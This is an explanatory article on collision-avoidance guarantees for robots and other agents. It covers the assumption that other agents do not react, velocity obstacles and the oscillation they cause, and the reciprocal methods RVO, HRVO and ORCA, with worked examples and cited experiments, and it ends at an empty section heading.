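# Safety guarantees that assume other agents will not react, and how they fail

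## What a safety guarantee assumes about other agents

A safety guarantee is a proof that a system, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a computer program, will not cause some specified harm as long as certain premises hold. If the system shares space or resources with others, some of the premises are about them, such as where they will go, how quickly they can move and whether they will give way. Many proofs assume that the others will carry on as they are, whatever the system does. That assumption is reasonable for a cupboard or a drifting boat, but not for people and machines that watch what is coming and adjust.

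Suppose two people are walking towards each other in a corridor wide enough for both. Each sees that they are about to collide and steps aside, as if the other person will not react. If both step towards the windows, they are face to face again. Both then step towards the wall, and the same thing happens. Either person's step would have worked if the other had kept walking straight.

Psychologists have reproduced the scene in the laboratory. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015) had 17 pairs of strangers approach each other on marked footholds, then pass in a short stretch where they could move freely. When the walkers chose their own side, they set off one way and finished the other way 57 times out of a possible 272. This never happened when the experimenter told both walkers beforehand which way to go. No walkers touched each other in either condition.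 Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) ran a similar task with 45 pairs in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*. Both walkers drifted the same way at nearly the same moment in 9.2% of passes when the free stretch was 20 centimetres long, and in 8.3% when it was 80. These are not rates for ordinary corridors, because the researchers dropped longer stretches after a pilot in which people passed each other too easily.

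### What the proof covers

Either of the two walkers can be the ego agent, the agent whose safety the proof is about. (An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do.) A guarantee for the ego agent might be that if the other person continues straight ahead at the present speed, the ego agent can prevent contact by moving half a metre to the left in time. The proof is correct and uses only easy geometry. It draws a conclusion from a premise about the other person, and every safety guarantee has this conditional form.

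Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as a bridge between a result about a mathematical model and a claim about a real machine in its surroundings. The result carries over only if the assumptions are true of the actual case. If the other walker sidesteps, the proof is still valid but does not apply to this corridor. The two may still pass without trouble, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it.

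Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on physical systems controlled by computers. Such assumptions include ones about the behaviour of other agents, and engineers rarely write any of them down precisely enough to test. The survey left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could show them to be false. The premise that other drivers will behave normally has the same defect, since after an accident one can always say that somebody did not.

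Many guarantees only limit the probability of a collision rather than ruling it out. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car and a pedestrian. Engineers predict the pedestrian's path, measure in recorded data how far real pedestrians stray from such predictions, and draw a margin around the path wide enough to contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. The car then keeps clear of the whole margin. The remaining 5% is the chance that the pedestrian strays outside the margin, assuming that this pedestrian behaves like the recorded ones. The chance that this assumption is false is an additional risk, which the calculation does not estimate.

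### Three premises about the others

The passive assumption is that other agents' behaviour does not depend on what the ego agent does. The others may move, even at random, so long as they do not respond to the ego agent. This makes planning simple, because the designer can predict the others first and choose a route afterwards. But the assumption is false for every reactive agent, meaning one that changes its behaviour in response to the ego agent. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha point out in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* that many collision-avoidance methods for robots treat the others as obstacles that move without perceiving anything. These include the original velocity obstacle, a method that rules out velocities leading to a crash. In the corridor, the passive assumption fails because the other person is trying to help.

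Under the reciprocal assumption, the other agents follow the same avoidance rule and do their share. Each agent can then make a smaller detour, and the proof can cover the pair. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two agents who both follow the rule neither collide nor swing back and forth. But if one is looking at a phone, or runs software from another maker, part of the detour does not happen.

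A designer who trusts neither premise can assume the worst case, that the others may do anything they are physically able to do. The guarantee then holds whether the others are clumsy, malicious, passive or cooperative, but it still depends on stated limits on how fast they can move and turn. The ego agent also needs more room and time. The person coming down the corridor could lunge sideways at any moment, so the ego agent may have to wait at the far end until the corridor is empty. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that planning methods with worst-case bounds tend to be too conservative, and that methods that model the interaction do better in practice but, before their own work, came without a safety guarantee.

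### Safety and progress

Waiting at one end of the corridor is safe, but it does not get anyone to the other end. Computer scientists met this problem early, in programs made of several processes that run at the same time. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separated two kinds of property that need different methods of proof. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport) defines a safety property as meaning that something bad never happens, and a liveness property as meaning that something good eventually does. A plainer word for liveness is progress, which means that the goal is eventually reached.

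One of Lamport's examples has a producer, which puts messages into a buffer of limited size, and a consumer, which takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. If the consumer never gets a turn to run, the producer fills the buffer and waits forever, but the safety property still holds. Lamport's safety proof allows for such runs, while a proof of progress has to exclude them. Owicki and Lamport make the general point that a safety proof does not need to assume that every process gets its turn, but many programs make progress only if that assumption is true. So an agent can sometimes keep itself safe without help from the others and still need their help to make progress.

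A safe agent can also fail to reach its goal because of how it chooses its moves. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes a "safe-agent" that rules out dangerous moves, then picks the remaining move that leaves the shortest path to its goal, ignoring other agents when it calculates that path. If another agent halts on the only shortest path, the safe-agent stops in front of it permanently, because every way around is longer. The remedy is to treat any neighbour that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and plan a new route. This assumes that an agent that has reached its goal will not move again.

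Agents that react to one another can fail in three ways:

- In a collision they touch, and safety is lost.
- In an oscillation they switch back and forth between the same choices, because each keeps answering the other's last move.
- In a deadlock every agent waits for another and none can move on. In the corridor, both people have stopped and both are saying "after you".

Owicki and Lamport list the absence of deadlock as a safety property, which is reasonable if being stuck counts as one of the bad things that must never happen. For collision avoidance, it is more useful to treat deadlock as a loss of progress, since two robots at a standstill have not violated a guarantee against collisions. Van den Berg and colleagues reserve the name "reciprocal dance" for oscillation in the corridor case, where the two agents do not agree on which side to pass, and distinguish it from an oscillation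 that can arise even when they do agree.

An oscillation can also turn into a collision. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, calls the corridor dance an "oscillating deadlock" and notes that it is typically just a nuisance for pedestrians, while vehicles cannot stop at once and may hit each other. In Johnson's simulation, a driver holds the throttle down towards a stationary cyclist while an automatic system brakes. The system intervened repeatedly, the car's speed rose and fell, and without any countermeasure the car struck the cyclist. The false premise was in the simplified model of the car's own motion, not in an assumption about another agent's reactions, since the cyclist never moved. Still, the car alternated between driving on and braking in the same pattern as the corridor dance, which shows how little margin a heavy vehicle has once the oscillation starts.

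### Each choice changes the other

A feedback loop causes the corridor dance. My choice changes yours, and your new choice changes what I should do. Stepping towards the windows was right when I decided to do it, because you were walking straight ahead. By the time I have done it, you have reacted to my approach, and I need to move differently.

The same loop undermines the statistical guarantee for the car. Suppose engineers record how pedestrians cross in front of a slow, cautious car. They use the data to calculate a safety margin, which allows the car to drive faster. But pedestrians cross differently in front of a faster car, so the margin no longer fits. If the engineers record new data and calculate a new margin, the car's driving changes again, and so does the way pedestrians cross. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Recording more data with the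 slow car would not help, because those data describe how people respond to a way of driving that the car no longer uses.

People can avoid or break this loop. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, more than nine in ten passes involved no mutual hesitation. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) reports that in the narrow aisles of a mock shop, two people seldom stayed on the same side after stepping aside. When they did, one of them stopped and let the other by, which works as long as only one person stops.

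Delay makes the loop harder to settle. When walkers in the experiment by Honma and colleagues moved the wrong way, the second began moving to the same side as the first about half a second later. The researchers interpret this as one person drawing the other along. Whatever the cause, each was moving before the other's last step had taken full effect.

### Why copies are a hard case

Copies of the same agent have particular trouble getting out of a loop of reacting to each other. Two robots with the same program, or several copies of one language model working on the same files, tend to reach the same conclusion from the same information at the same moment. If one yields, so does the other, and if one then notices that both have yielded and decides to go, the other does the same. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots get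 through doorways, hallways and similar tight places, describes how agents with identical incentives and information have several equally good ways to pass, and can end in deadlock or oscillation if nothing selects one of them.

Thinking alike is not always harmful. Two copies of an agent that both keep to their own right will pass each other in a corridor, because the same rule gives them compatible moves. But at a doorway wide enough for only one, one agent has to go first, and two copies in mirror-image positions with the same fixed rule cannot take different actions. They need some form of symmetry breaking, which is anything that makes them act differently, such as a random choice, an order of priority or a message.

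There is some evidence that people get in each other's way more when they walk in step. In the experiment by Honma and colleagues, wrong-way moves were most frequent when the walkers stepped in time with each other, had two metres of free space and had started on opposite feet, which are on the same side of the corridor when two people face each other. This is weak evidence, because there were only 17 pairs and the three conditions mattered only in combination. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) gives clearer results, though for simulated pedestrians. It gave each of two pedestrians a plan for their own path and a belief about the other's, and ran each of five set-ups 100 times. When identical walkers started in the middle of the pavement, both changed sides at least twice in 6 of 100 runs. This never happened when they started ten centimetres off centre, on different sides,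 or when one tolerated slightly more risk than the other. Real walkers seem to create such differences themselves. Sato and colleagues found less hesitation when the two people's heads had already turned apart in the last few tenths of a second before either moved aside.

The obvious remedy is a convention, such as keeping right, but this assumes that the other agent follows the same convention. When both of Siebinga's simulated pedestrians expected to be passed on the same side, 3 runs in 100 turned into a dance, which is too close to the 6 without a convention to mean much. When one expected left and the other right, 26 runs did, and 25 ended in a collision. The simulated pedestrians could not speak or wave as real ones would, so the number of collisions is probably too high for a real pavement. Even so, pedestrians with conflicting conventions did far worse than those with none.

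## Velocity obstacles, and why two avoiding agents oscillate

A velocity obstacle (VO) is the set of velocities that would make an agent collide with another object if that object kept its current velocity. To avoid the collision, the agent picks a velocity outside the set. The assumption that the object will keep its velocity fails when the object is a second agent doing the same calculation, because that agent will also change its velocity.

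Navigators have reportedly used the construction behind velocity obstacles since at least 1903, long before roboticists did. Fast steamships made it important to work out the course and speed of other vessels in sight, and in 1892 Prince Louis of Battenberg invented an instrument for tracking a ship's position relative to others, according to the National Maritime Museum's catalogue entry *Battenberg's Course Indicator Mark III*. Miller's *Instructions for the use of Martin's Mooring Board and Battenburg's Course Indicator* (1911) explained its use for the Admiralty.

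Researchers then kept rediscovering it. Tychonievich, Zaret and colleagues (1989), in *A Maneuvering-Board Approach to Path Planning with Moving Obstacles*, adapted the navigators' plotting method to obstacles that may change course at any time. Others published the same idea as "collision cones" in 1998 and as "forbidden velocity maps" in 2009. Fiorini and Shiller's *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (1998) became the standard account for robots, five years after their first paper on the method. Vesentini, Muradore and Fiorini (2024), in *A survey on Velocity Obstacle paradigm*, trace three decades of research back to that early work. The method is still in use, and another survey, *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), describes it as attractive for service, warehouse and aerial robots because it needs little computing power.

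### Building the cone

Take two disc-shaped robots, A and B, each with a radius of 0.5 m. Their centres are 10 m apart on an open floor, and each is heading straight for the other at 1 m/s. If neither changes course, their edges touch after 4.5 seconds.

To find A's forbidden velocities, Fiorini and Shiller shrink A to a point and enlarge B by A's radius, so that B has a radius of 1 m. The point meets the enlarged disc exactly when the two real discs would touch. They then subtract B's velocity from A's to get A's velocity relative to B, which in the example is 2 m/s, pointing straight at B. Any relative velocity that points at the enlarged disc leads to a collision. These velocities fill a cone (on a flat floor, a wedge) between the two lines from A that just touch the disc. The sine of the cone's half-angle is the enlarged radius divided by the distance to B's center, or 1/10, so the half-angle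 is about 5.7 degrees.

The last step is to add B's velocity back to every velocity in the cone. The cone keeps its shape, but its tip moves from zero to B's velocity, and it now contains A's own velocities rather than relative ones. This shifted cone is the velocity obstacle. If p is the position of B as seen from A, R is the sum of the two radii, and vA and vB are the velocities, it is the set

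{ vA : |p − (vA − vB)t| ≤ R for some time t ≥ 0 }

With several objects, A has to stay outside all of their cones at once. With only B, the smallest change in relative velocity that gets A out of the cone is at right angles to the nearer edge. Its size is the relative speed times the sine of the half-angle, so 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 m/s.

The definition counts every future collision, however distant. Fiorini and Shiller note that this rules out some harmless manoeuvres, because the robot could still change course later, and they suggest considering only imminent collisions. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) defines this version by letting t run only up to a time horizon. The horizon cuts off the tip of the cone, which contains the slowest approaches. With a horizon of 3 seconds, A would ignore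 B until their centres were 7 m apart. The smallest velocity change that avoids a collision would then be about 0.29 m/s, so A would have to turn more sharply than if it had reacted earlier.

### Why a velocity outside the cone is safe

Suppose that A and B are not touching, that A has taken up a velocity outside the full cone, and that B keeps its velocity. Seen from B, A moves in a straight line at constant speed. Dietrich and colleagues show that the distance d between the two centres then obeys

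d² = s²(t − T)² + D²

where s is the relative speed, T is the time at which the centres are closest, and D is their distance at that time. The first term on the right cannot be negative, so d never falls below D.

If T is in the future, a velocity outside the cone gives a D greater than R, so the discs never touch. If T is now or in the past, the centres will only move further apart, so discs that are separate now stay separate. In the remaining case, the relative speed is zero and the distance does not change. D alone is therefore a poor warning signal, because two ships that have just passed close to each other have a small D but are in no danger.

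The proof uses the premise about B when it treats the path as a straight line. Fiorini and Shiller state the premise openly and have the robot recalculate at regular intervals in case an obstacle changes velocity. They also restrict the robot to velocities it can reach within the next interval.

In Fiorini and Shiller's main demonstration, a robotic car in the left lane had to reach an exit on the right, past two other vehicles. One rule they tried was to take the fastest safe velocity that pointed roughly towards the goal, and it brought the car across in front of both vehicles in 3.56 seconds. The other vehicles held their speed throughout, which a human driver might not do when somebody cuts across the lane. When one of the vehicles was made slightly faster, the car following the same rule avoided a collision but missed the exit.

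### Both robots make the whole change

If B runs the same program as A, each robot measures the other's velocity, finds that it is on a collision course, and makes the smallest change that would avoid a collision if the other went straight on. Here that is a turn of about 11.5 degrees with no change of speed. If both turn to their own left, their relative velocity changes by 0.4 m/s, twice what was needed, and their centres are set to pass 2 m apart instead of 1 m.

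So far the only harm is a longer detour. But A prefers to go straight to its goal, so at the next decision it checks whether going straight is safe given B's new velocity. It is, because B's turn is enough to prevent the collision by itself. B reaches the same conclusion about A, so both turn back toward their goals and are on a collision course again.

Van den Berg and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Their symmetry lemma states that A's velocity lies in the velocity obstacle that B creates for A exactly when B's velocity lies in the one that A creates for B. This holds because whether two discs collide depends on the difference between their velocities, which has the same size whichever disc one starts from. When A swerved, it chose a new velocity that was safe against B's old one, so by the lemma B's old velocity is safe against A's new one. Likewise,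 A's old velocity is safe against B's new one. Once both have swerved, both old velocities pass the safety test, and if both robots prefer them, both go back to them.

The lemma compares velocities from one fixed pair of positions, but real robots move between decisions. That movement makes no difference in the example. The table follows A and B through two decisions a quarter of a second apart, an interval van den Berg and colleagues used in their simulations.

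| Decision | What the robots do | Closest distance between centres if they carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | Both go straight | 0 m: collision |
| First, as each robot predicts it | One turns, the other goes straight | 1.00 m: edges just graze |
| First, as it happens | Both turn left | 1.99 m |
| Second, as each robot predicts it | One straightens up, the other holds its turn | 1.05 m |
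| Second, as it happens | Both straighten up | 0.10 m: collision |

The robots oscillated even though both turned left and so agreed on how to pass each other. Disagreement about which side to pass on is a separate problem. With more robots, the paths become harder to follow. When van den Berg and colleagues simulated 12 robots using velocity obstacles to cross to the opposite side of a circle, the paths were chaotic and full of swerves.

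Oscillation does not always lead to a collision. In each full cycle, A and B make twice the necessary change for half the time and no change for the other half, so the average is exactly the change needed. If they could turn instantly, they would zigzag past each other in about 5 seconds, after ten swerves each. Their edges would just graze, so a small safety margin would keep them apart.

### Which premise failed

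At every decision, A correctly proves that its chosen velocity would be safe if B kept its current velocity. But B keeps that velocity for only a quarter of a second, then changes course because of what A did. B turns when A has been going straight, and goes straight when A has turned. The passive assumption therefore fails systematically, since A's own last move makes its prediction wrong every time.

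Recalculating does not stop two reactive agents from oscillating, because each agent's new calculation causes the other's next change of course. It does work when a robot is avoiding a boat that is following a bend in a river. The boat's next move does not depend on the robot's last one, so each new calculation corrects the previous error.

A also breaks the premise if it returns to its straight course as soon as the test allows, because its last proof assumed the velocity it has just given up. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from discs to robots with straight sides and corners, and its guarantee requires both robots to maintain their current velocities.

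Shiller, one of the method's inventors, disputes the usual view that the velocity obstacle causes the oscillations. In *From NLVO to NAO*, Stern and Shiller (2025) call that view "misleading" and attribute the oscillations to "inconsistent selection of the avoiding velocity". They have a point, because the symmetry lemma shows only that the old velocities are allowed again, and van den Berg and colleagues themselves say that the robots return to those velocities if they prefer them. If A and B held their turns until they had passed, they would pass smoothly, with almost a metre between their edges.

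But the designer still needs a rule for how long to hold a turn, and the cone doesn't help, because it looks the same whether B has turned permanently or will turn back at the first chance. The unnecessary half of the detour also remains. Stern and Shiller's worked examples put a robot among vehicles that keep to their lanes, so the examples do not test whether consistent selection is enough between robots that react to each other. The lemma does establish that a passive safety test combined with a preference for the straight line will oscillate.

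### When an oscillation becomes dangerous

The zigzag is harmless if it starts when the robots are 10 m apart and they can turn instantly. The necessary change in velocity grows as they get closer, from 0.4 m/s at 5 m to 1 m/s at 2 m. Real robots also need time to change velocity. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* that a robot can choose a safe velocity and still collide before reaching it.

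Suppose that A and B can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². If B goes straight on and A avoids it only by steering sideways, A has to start while their centres are still about 3.1 m apart. If both steer sideways in compatible directions, 2.4 m is enough. Between those two distances, they can avoid a collision by steering only if both turn. This range is the worst place for a program that straightens up whenever it detects the other robot turning. The robots cross it in little more than a third of a second, which leaves time for one or two decisions. Robots that meet at a blind corner may first detect each other within this range.

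Delayed sensing makes each swing longer. If A and B see each other's velocity one decision late, each keeps turning for two decisions instead of one, then goes straight for two. During the second straight decision, both are on a collision course that neither has detected.

Limited acceleration can also help. Stern and Shiller remark that a robot often cannot make the full change in a single time step. If A and B could each manage only half of it, their changes would add up to roughly what was needed, and neither could return to its original course without making a collision likely again. In the 10 m example, a limit of 0.4 m/s² would have this effect. The reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO) method is designed to achieve the same thing by having each agent make only part of the change.

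Sánchez Roncero, Cabral Muchacho and Ögren (2024), in *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions*, measured this effect by simulating robots that had to swap places across a circle. The robots had the size and preferred speed of A and B, and an acceleration limit of 1 m/s². Each group size was run ten times. With velocity obstacles, groups of two and four robots had no collisions, groups of eight averaged 0.8 per run, and groups of twelve averaged 15. With RVO, groups of twelve averaged 0.3. For two robots the methods were almost equally fast, at 15.2 and 15.1 seconds, as one would expect if the zigzag averages out.

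Both methods used the same rule for choosing among velocities and differed only in their assumptions about the other robots, so the gap between 15 and 0.3 collisions is good evidence that assuming the others are passive substantially increases collisions in a crowd. The exact figures are less reliable because the researchers tuned the settings by hand with little effort. Their selection rule also let a robot choose a velocity inside a cone, at a penalty, so some of the 15 collisions may be due to crowding rather than oscillation. Every robot reached its goal in these runs, so the method would have looked completely successful if judged only by arrivals.

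Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also write that none of the classical velocity-obstacle papers guarantee safety from collisions. This is consistent with the proof above, which covers only one choice of velocity among objects that keep theirs. The proof does not cover a whole journey among robots that repeatedly change velocity.

### What better prediction cures

A straight line is a crude prediction of where another agent will go, and Stern and Shiller describe several better ones. The nonlinear velocity obstacle replaces the straight line with the path that the other agent is known or expected to follow. It contains the constant velocities that would bring A to the other agent's position at some future moment, and these velocities form a warped cone. The acceleration obstacle contains accelerations instead of velocities, and assumes that the other agent holds its present acceleration. In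 the 10 m example, A could avoid the collision without a sudden turn by accelerating sideways at about 0.08 m/s² throughout the approach. The nonlinear acceleration obstacle combines the two ideas.

These methods correct errors about agents that follow their own path regardless of what others do. On a curved road, a car that will stay in the next lane can seem to be on a collision course if its velocity is extended in a straight line. The ordinary velocity obstacle would make A brake or speed up unnecessarily. Stern and Shiller also simulated a roundabout with 30 vehicles in three lanes. A vehicle crossed without a collision using one constant acceleration, chosen to account for the vehicles' circular paths. When they instead kept correcting the acceleration using the simpler acceleration obstacle, there were several collisions. *Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments using Acceleration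 Obstacles* (2025) likewise reports that a robot needs fewer adjustments if it takes curved paths into account.

An earlier method finds the edge of the acceleration obstacle by looking for paths that just graze the other disc. Gao and colleagues show that such a path can graze the disc at one moment and cut through it at another, so some points on the calculated edge are not on the true one. They replace the curved edge with straight lines that provably have every acceleration leading to a collision on one side, and report simulations with up to 1,000 agents. They still assume that each obstacle holds a constant acceleration within each control cycle.

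None of this removes the symmetry. If A and B hold constant accelerations, then for given positions and velocities, whether they collide depends only on the difference between those accelerations. Once both have begun to accelerate sideways, each calculates that the other's acceleration is enough to avoid a collision, so it stops its own. They would switch their accelerations on and off instead of zigzagging. This is gentler, because a robot that stops accelerating keeps its new direction, at least until a rule that steers it towards its goal turns it back.

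A wider safety margin does not remove the symmetry either. Dietrich and colleagues enlarge the velocity obstacle to allow for limited errors in measuring the other agent's position and velocity. If A allows for B's velocity being off by 0.1 m/s in any direction, A must change its own velocity by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. But B runs the same program and also changes by 0.3 m/s, three times what A allowed for. At the next decision, B's turn satisfies even A's wider margin, and A straightens up as before. The change always exceeds the allowance by the original 0.2 m/s, so with an allowance of 0.5 m/s, both agents would change by 0.7 m/s.

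A could instead try to predict how B will respond. Van den Berg and colleagues discuss an earlier method that does this, Kluge and Prassler's recursive velocity obstacles. Each agent chooses its velocity from what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and so on to some fixed depth. In the head-on example, if A expects B to go straight, A should turn. If A expects B to have reasoned that way and turned, A should go straight. One level deeper, A should turn again. The answer flips with every level and may never settle, as van den Berg and colleagues note. Two copies of the same program also stop at the same depth, so either both turn or both go straight.

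## Reciprocal avoidance: dividing the work between agents

One way to stop the oscillation is for each robot to predict how the other will react. *Recursive Probabilistic Velocity Obstacles for Reflective Navigation* (Kluge and Prassler, 2006) presents a recursive method for this, and Kluge's doctoral thesis, *Motion Coordination for a Mobile Robot in Dynamic Environments* (2004), shows how the method behaves at different depths of reasoning.

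Each robot reasons to a fixed depth. At depth 0 it heads for its goal and ignores the other agents. At depth 1 it uses their measured velocities, which gives an ordinary velocity obstacle with some allowance for uncertainty. At depth 2 it assumes that the others reason at depth 1, at depth 3 that they reason at depth 2, and so on. From depth 1 upwards, the robot scores each velocity it can reach by multiplying how useful that velocity is for reaching the goal by the probability that it avoids a collision, then takes the velocity with the highest score.

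In Kluge's simulations, a depth-2 robot that met a depth-1 robot head-on expected it to give way and strayed less from its own path. A depth-3 robot expected a pushy partner and moved aside more decisively, which Kluge thinks would suit a considerate service robot. Robots that reasoned to the same depth had more trouble. In one simulation, a fast robot came up behind a slow one. When both were at depth 2, neither moved aside, and the slow one sped up to avoid being hit. When both were at depth 3, they first moved to the same side, and then a small difference between them grew until they could pass.

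Each robot assumes that the other stopped reasoning one level earlier, so two robots running the same program are always wrong about each other. Kluge notes that their choices can alternate between odd and even depths. Reciprocal methods look for a rule that works when both agents follow it, rather than having each agent try to reason one level further than the other.

### Each agent makes half the change

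The reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO), which van den Berg and colleagues introduced in 2008, needs only a small change to the original method. Agent A finds a velocity outside B's cone as before, but then takes the average of that velocity and its current one. So A must avoid any velocity v that would put it inside the cone if it made the same change twice over:

RVO = { v : 2v − vA is in the velocity obstacle of B }

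On a diagram, the cone keeps its shape, but its tip moves from B's velocity to the midpoint between the two agents' velocities.

In the earlier example, A and B are 10 m apart and heading straight at each other at 1 m/s. Their velocities are opposite, so the midpoint, where the tip of the cone now lies, is zero. A's velocity is 1 m/s from the tip instead of 2 m/s, and the nearest edge of the cone is 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 m/s away. A turns by about 5.7 degrees, half as much as before, and B does the same. Together they change their relative velocity by 0.2 m/s, which is just enough for the two agents to graze each other.

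Van den Berg and colleagues prove three results about this rule.

Two agents do not collide if each picks a velocity outside the other's RVO and both pass on the same side, say the left. Call the new velocities v'A and v'B. A's choice means that the relative velocity 2v'A − vA − vB lies to the left of the cone of dangerous relative velocities, and B's choice means that vA + vB − 2v'B does too. The average of these two is the actual new relative velocity, v'A − v'B. The region to the left of the cone's left edge is a half-plane, which contains the average of any two of its points, so the new relative velocity is safe.

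The argument fails if the agents choose different sides, because the average of a point left of the cone and a point right of it can be inside the cone. If A turns to its left and B to its right, both drift towards the same wall at the same speed. Neither has moved sideways relative to the other, so they are still on a collision course.

The second result is that the agents choose the same side if each takes the permitted velocity closest to its current one. If the smallest change that works for A is u, the smallest that works for B is −u, and these opposite changes take them past each other on the same side. When A and B are exactly head-on, the left and right edges of the cone are equally close, so the rule needs a way to break ties, such as always turning left.

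Third, the agents do not oscillate. The tip of the RVO is at the average of the two velocities. When A adds u and B subtracts u, the average stays the same, so the RVO does not move and still contains A's old velocity. With ordinary velocity obstacles, B's turn made A's old course look safe again, but here that course stays off limits until the robots draw level about 5 seconds later, because the cone widens as they approach.

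In the generalised version, the agents can split the change unequally, with A taking a share α and B taking 1 − α. The tip of A's cone is at (1 − α)vA + αvB, and the three results still hold. If A has right of way and takes a quarter of the change, it changes its velocity by 0.05 m/s and B changes its velocity by 0.15 m/s. With α = 1, A uses the ordinary velocity obstacle and makes the whole change itself.

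When van den Berg and colleagues simulated 12 agents crossing a circle, RVO replaced the chaotic paths with smooth ones, and no agents collided. They also sent four groups of 25 agents through narrow passages in opposite directions, and all of them eventually got through.

### Reciprocal dances

The second result requires each agent to take the permitted velocity closest to its current one. Agents heading for a goal usually take the one closest to their preferred velocity instead, which points straight at the goal. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues show in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* how this can lead two robots, A and B, to choose different sides for passing each other. A's goal may be off to the right when the permitted velocity closest to its current one is on the left. Or a third robot may block the left, forcing A to go right. B knows nothing about A's goal and may still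 expect to pass on the left.

The result is a reciprocal dance like the one in the corridor. Snape and colleagues point out that in some configurations the dance can continue forever, because the robots' best velocities in one step lead them to the same pair of choices again.

The remedy is the hybrid reciprocal velocity obstacle (HRVO). Each robot checks on which side of the RVO's centre line its own velocity lies, and that is the correct side to pass on. By symmetry, both robots get the same answer. Each robot then replaces the edge of the RVO on the wrong side with the edge of the ordinary velocity obstacle. As a result, a robot that passes on the correct side makes half the velocity change needed to avoid a collision and relies on the other robot for the rest, while one that passes on the wrong side has to make the whole change itself.

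Suppose that in the example the correct side is the left, but A's goal pulls it to the right. A must change its velocity by 0.1 m/s to go left and by 0.2 m/s to go right, so a weak preference for the right is no longer enough to make it go right. If A goes right anyway while B makes its usual half of the avoiding change to the left, they are still on a collision course, with their centres due to pass about half a metre apart. But A's change was twice as large as B's, so the relative velocity is now to the right of the centre line, and both robots treat the right as the correct side at the next decision. With RVO, the two changes would have cancelled out and left the robots exactly head-on again.

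Snape and colleagues tested HRVO on five iRobot Create robots, wheeled discs 34 cm across, which started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side. With ordinary velocity obstacles the robots oscillated. With RVO they began with a "reciprocal dance", repeatedly choosing the same side to pass on. With HRVO they did neither. An overhead camera measured positions to within a centimetre, but a separate program controlled each robot and the programs did not communicate.

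An earlier paper by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, describes four robots crossing a rectangle diagonally at a preferred speed of 0.25 m/s, with 15 camera readings a second. When the speed was raised to 0.4 m/s and the readings were cut to 5 a second, each robot travelled 8 cm between readings instead of less than 2 cm, but there were still no collisions or oscillations. Both papers show the paths from these runs, which is enough to establish that HRVO can prevent dances among a few robots, but neither gives a failure rate over repeated trials.

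### ORCA: one line per neighbour

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) rules out passing on the wrong side, which HRVO only discourages. *Reciprocal n-body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha, 2009) introduced ORCA, and *Independent Navigation of Multiple Robots and Virtual Agents* (Snape, Guy and colleagues, 2010) gives a compact version.

A starts from the set of relative velocities that lead to a collision with B within a time horizon of τ seconds. It then finds u, the smallest change in relative velocity that reaches the boundary of this set, and n, the direction pointing straight out of the set at that point. A is responsible for at least half of u, so its permitted velocities are

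{ v : (v − (vA + ½u)) · n ≥ 0 }

This is a half-plane, everything on one side of a straight line. The line is perpendicular to n and passes through the velocity A would have after making exactly half the change. B does the same calculation with −u and −n.

In the example, with a horizon of 10 seconds, u is 0.2 m/s and each robot's half is 0.1 m/s. A's line passes through zero velocity and points 5.7 degrees to the left of straight ahead. A may take any velocity on or to the left of this line, so it can turn more sharply than necessary, slow down along the line, or stop. It may not pass on the right, even if its goal is there.

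The proof that this is safe takes one addition. A's new velocity satisfies its inequality and B's satisfies the mirror image. Added together, they give

(v'A − v'B − (vA − vB + u)) · n ≥ 0

So the new relative velocity is on or beyond the line that touches the dangerous set at its nearest boundary point. The set is convex (it has no dents), so it lies entirely on the other side of that line. A and B therefore cannot collide within τ seconds if they keep their new velocities. If every agent can find a permitted velocity at every decision, each choice renews the guarantee before the previous one expires, and no two agents ever collide.

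With several neighbours, A draws one line for each and must choose a velocity on the permitted side of every line. The velocity must also lie within a circle set by A's maximum speed. A picks the allowed velocity closest to its preferred one. This is a linear program, a search for the best point in a region with straight edges, with a small adjustment for the circle. It is quick to solve because it has only two unknowns. The velocities outside several cones, by contrast, can form separate regions. To search them, Van den Berg and colleagues' RVO program tested 250 candidate velocities for each agent at each step, while the HRVO program compared the points where the edges of the cones cross.

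The straight lines also rule out many velocities that would be safe. *NH-TTC* (2019), which presents a competing method, simulates one robot meeting two others coming the other way. Under ORCA, the lone robot tended not to move forward until the other two had gone round it.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, groups of robots swapped places across a circle with a radius of 10 m, all using the same method. ORCA had no collisions, but it slowed down considerably as the group grew, taking 12.4 seconds with 4 robots, 14.5 with 8 and 22.1 with 12. The acceleration-based method that Gao and colleagues propose took 12.4, 13.0 and 13.3 seconds for the same group sizes. All the robots meet in the middle in this test, so ordinary traffic would probably slow ORCA less.

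### When no permitted velocity is left

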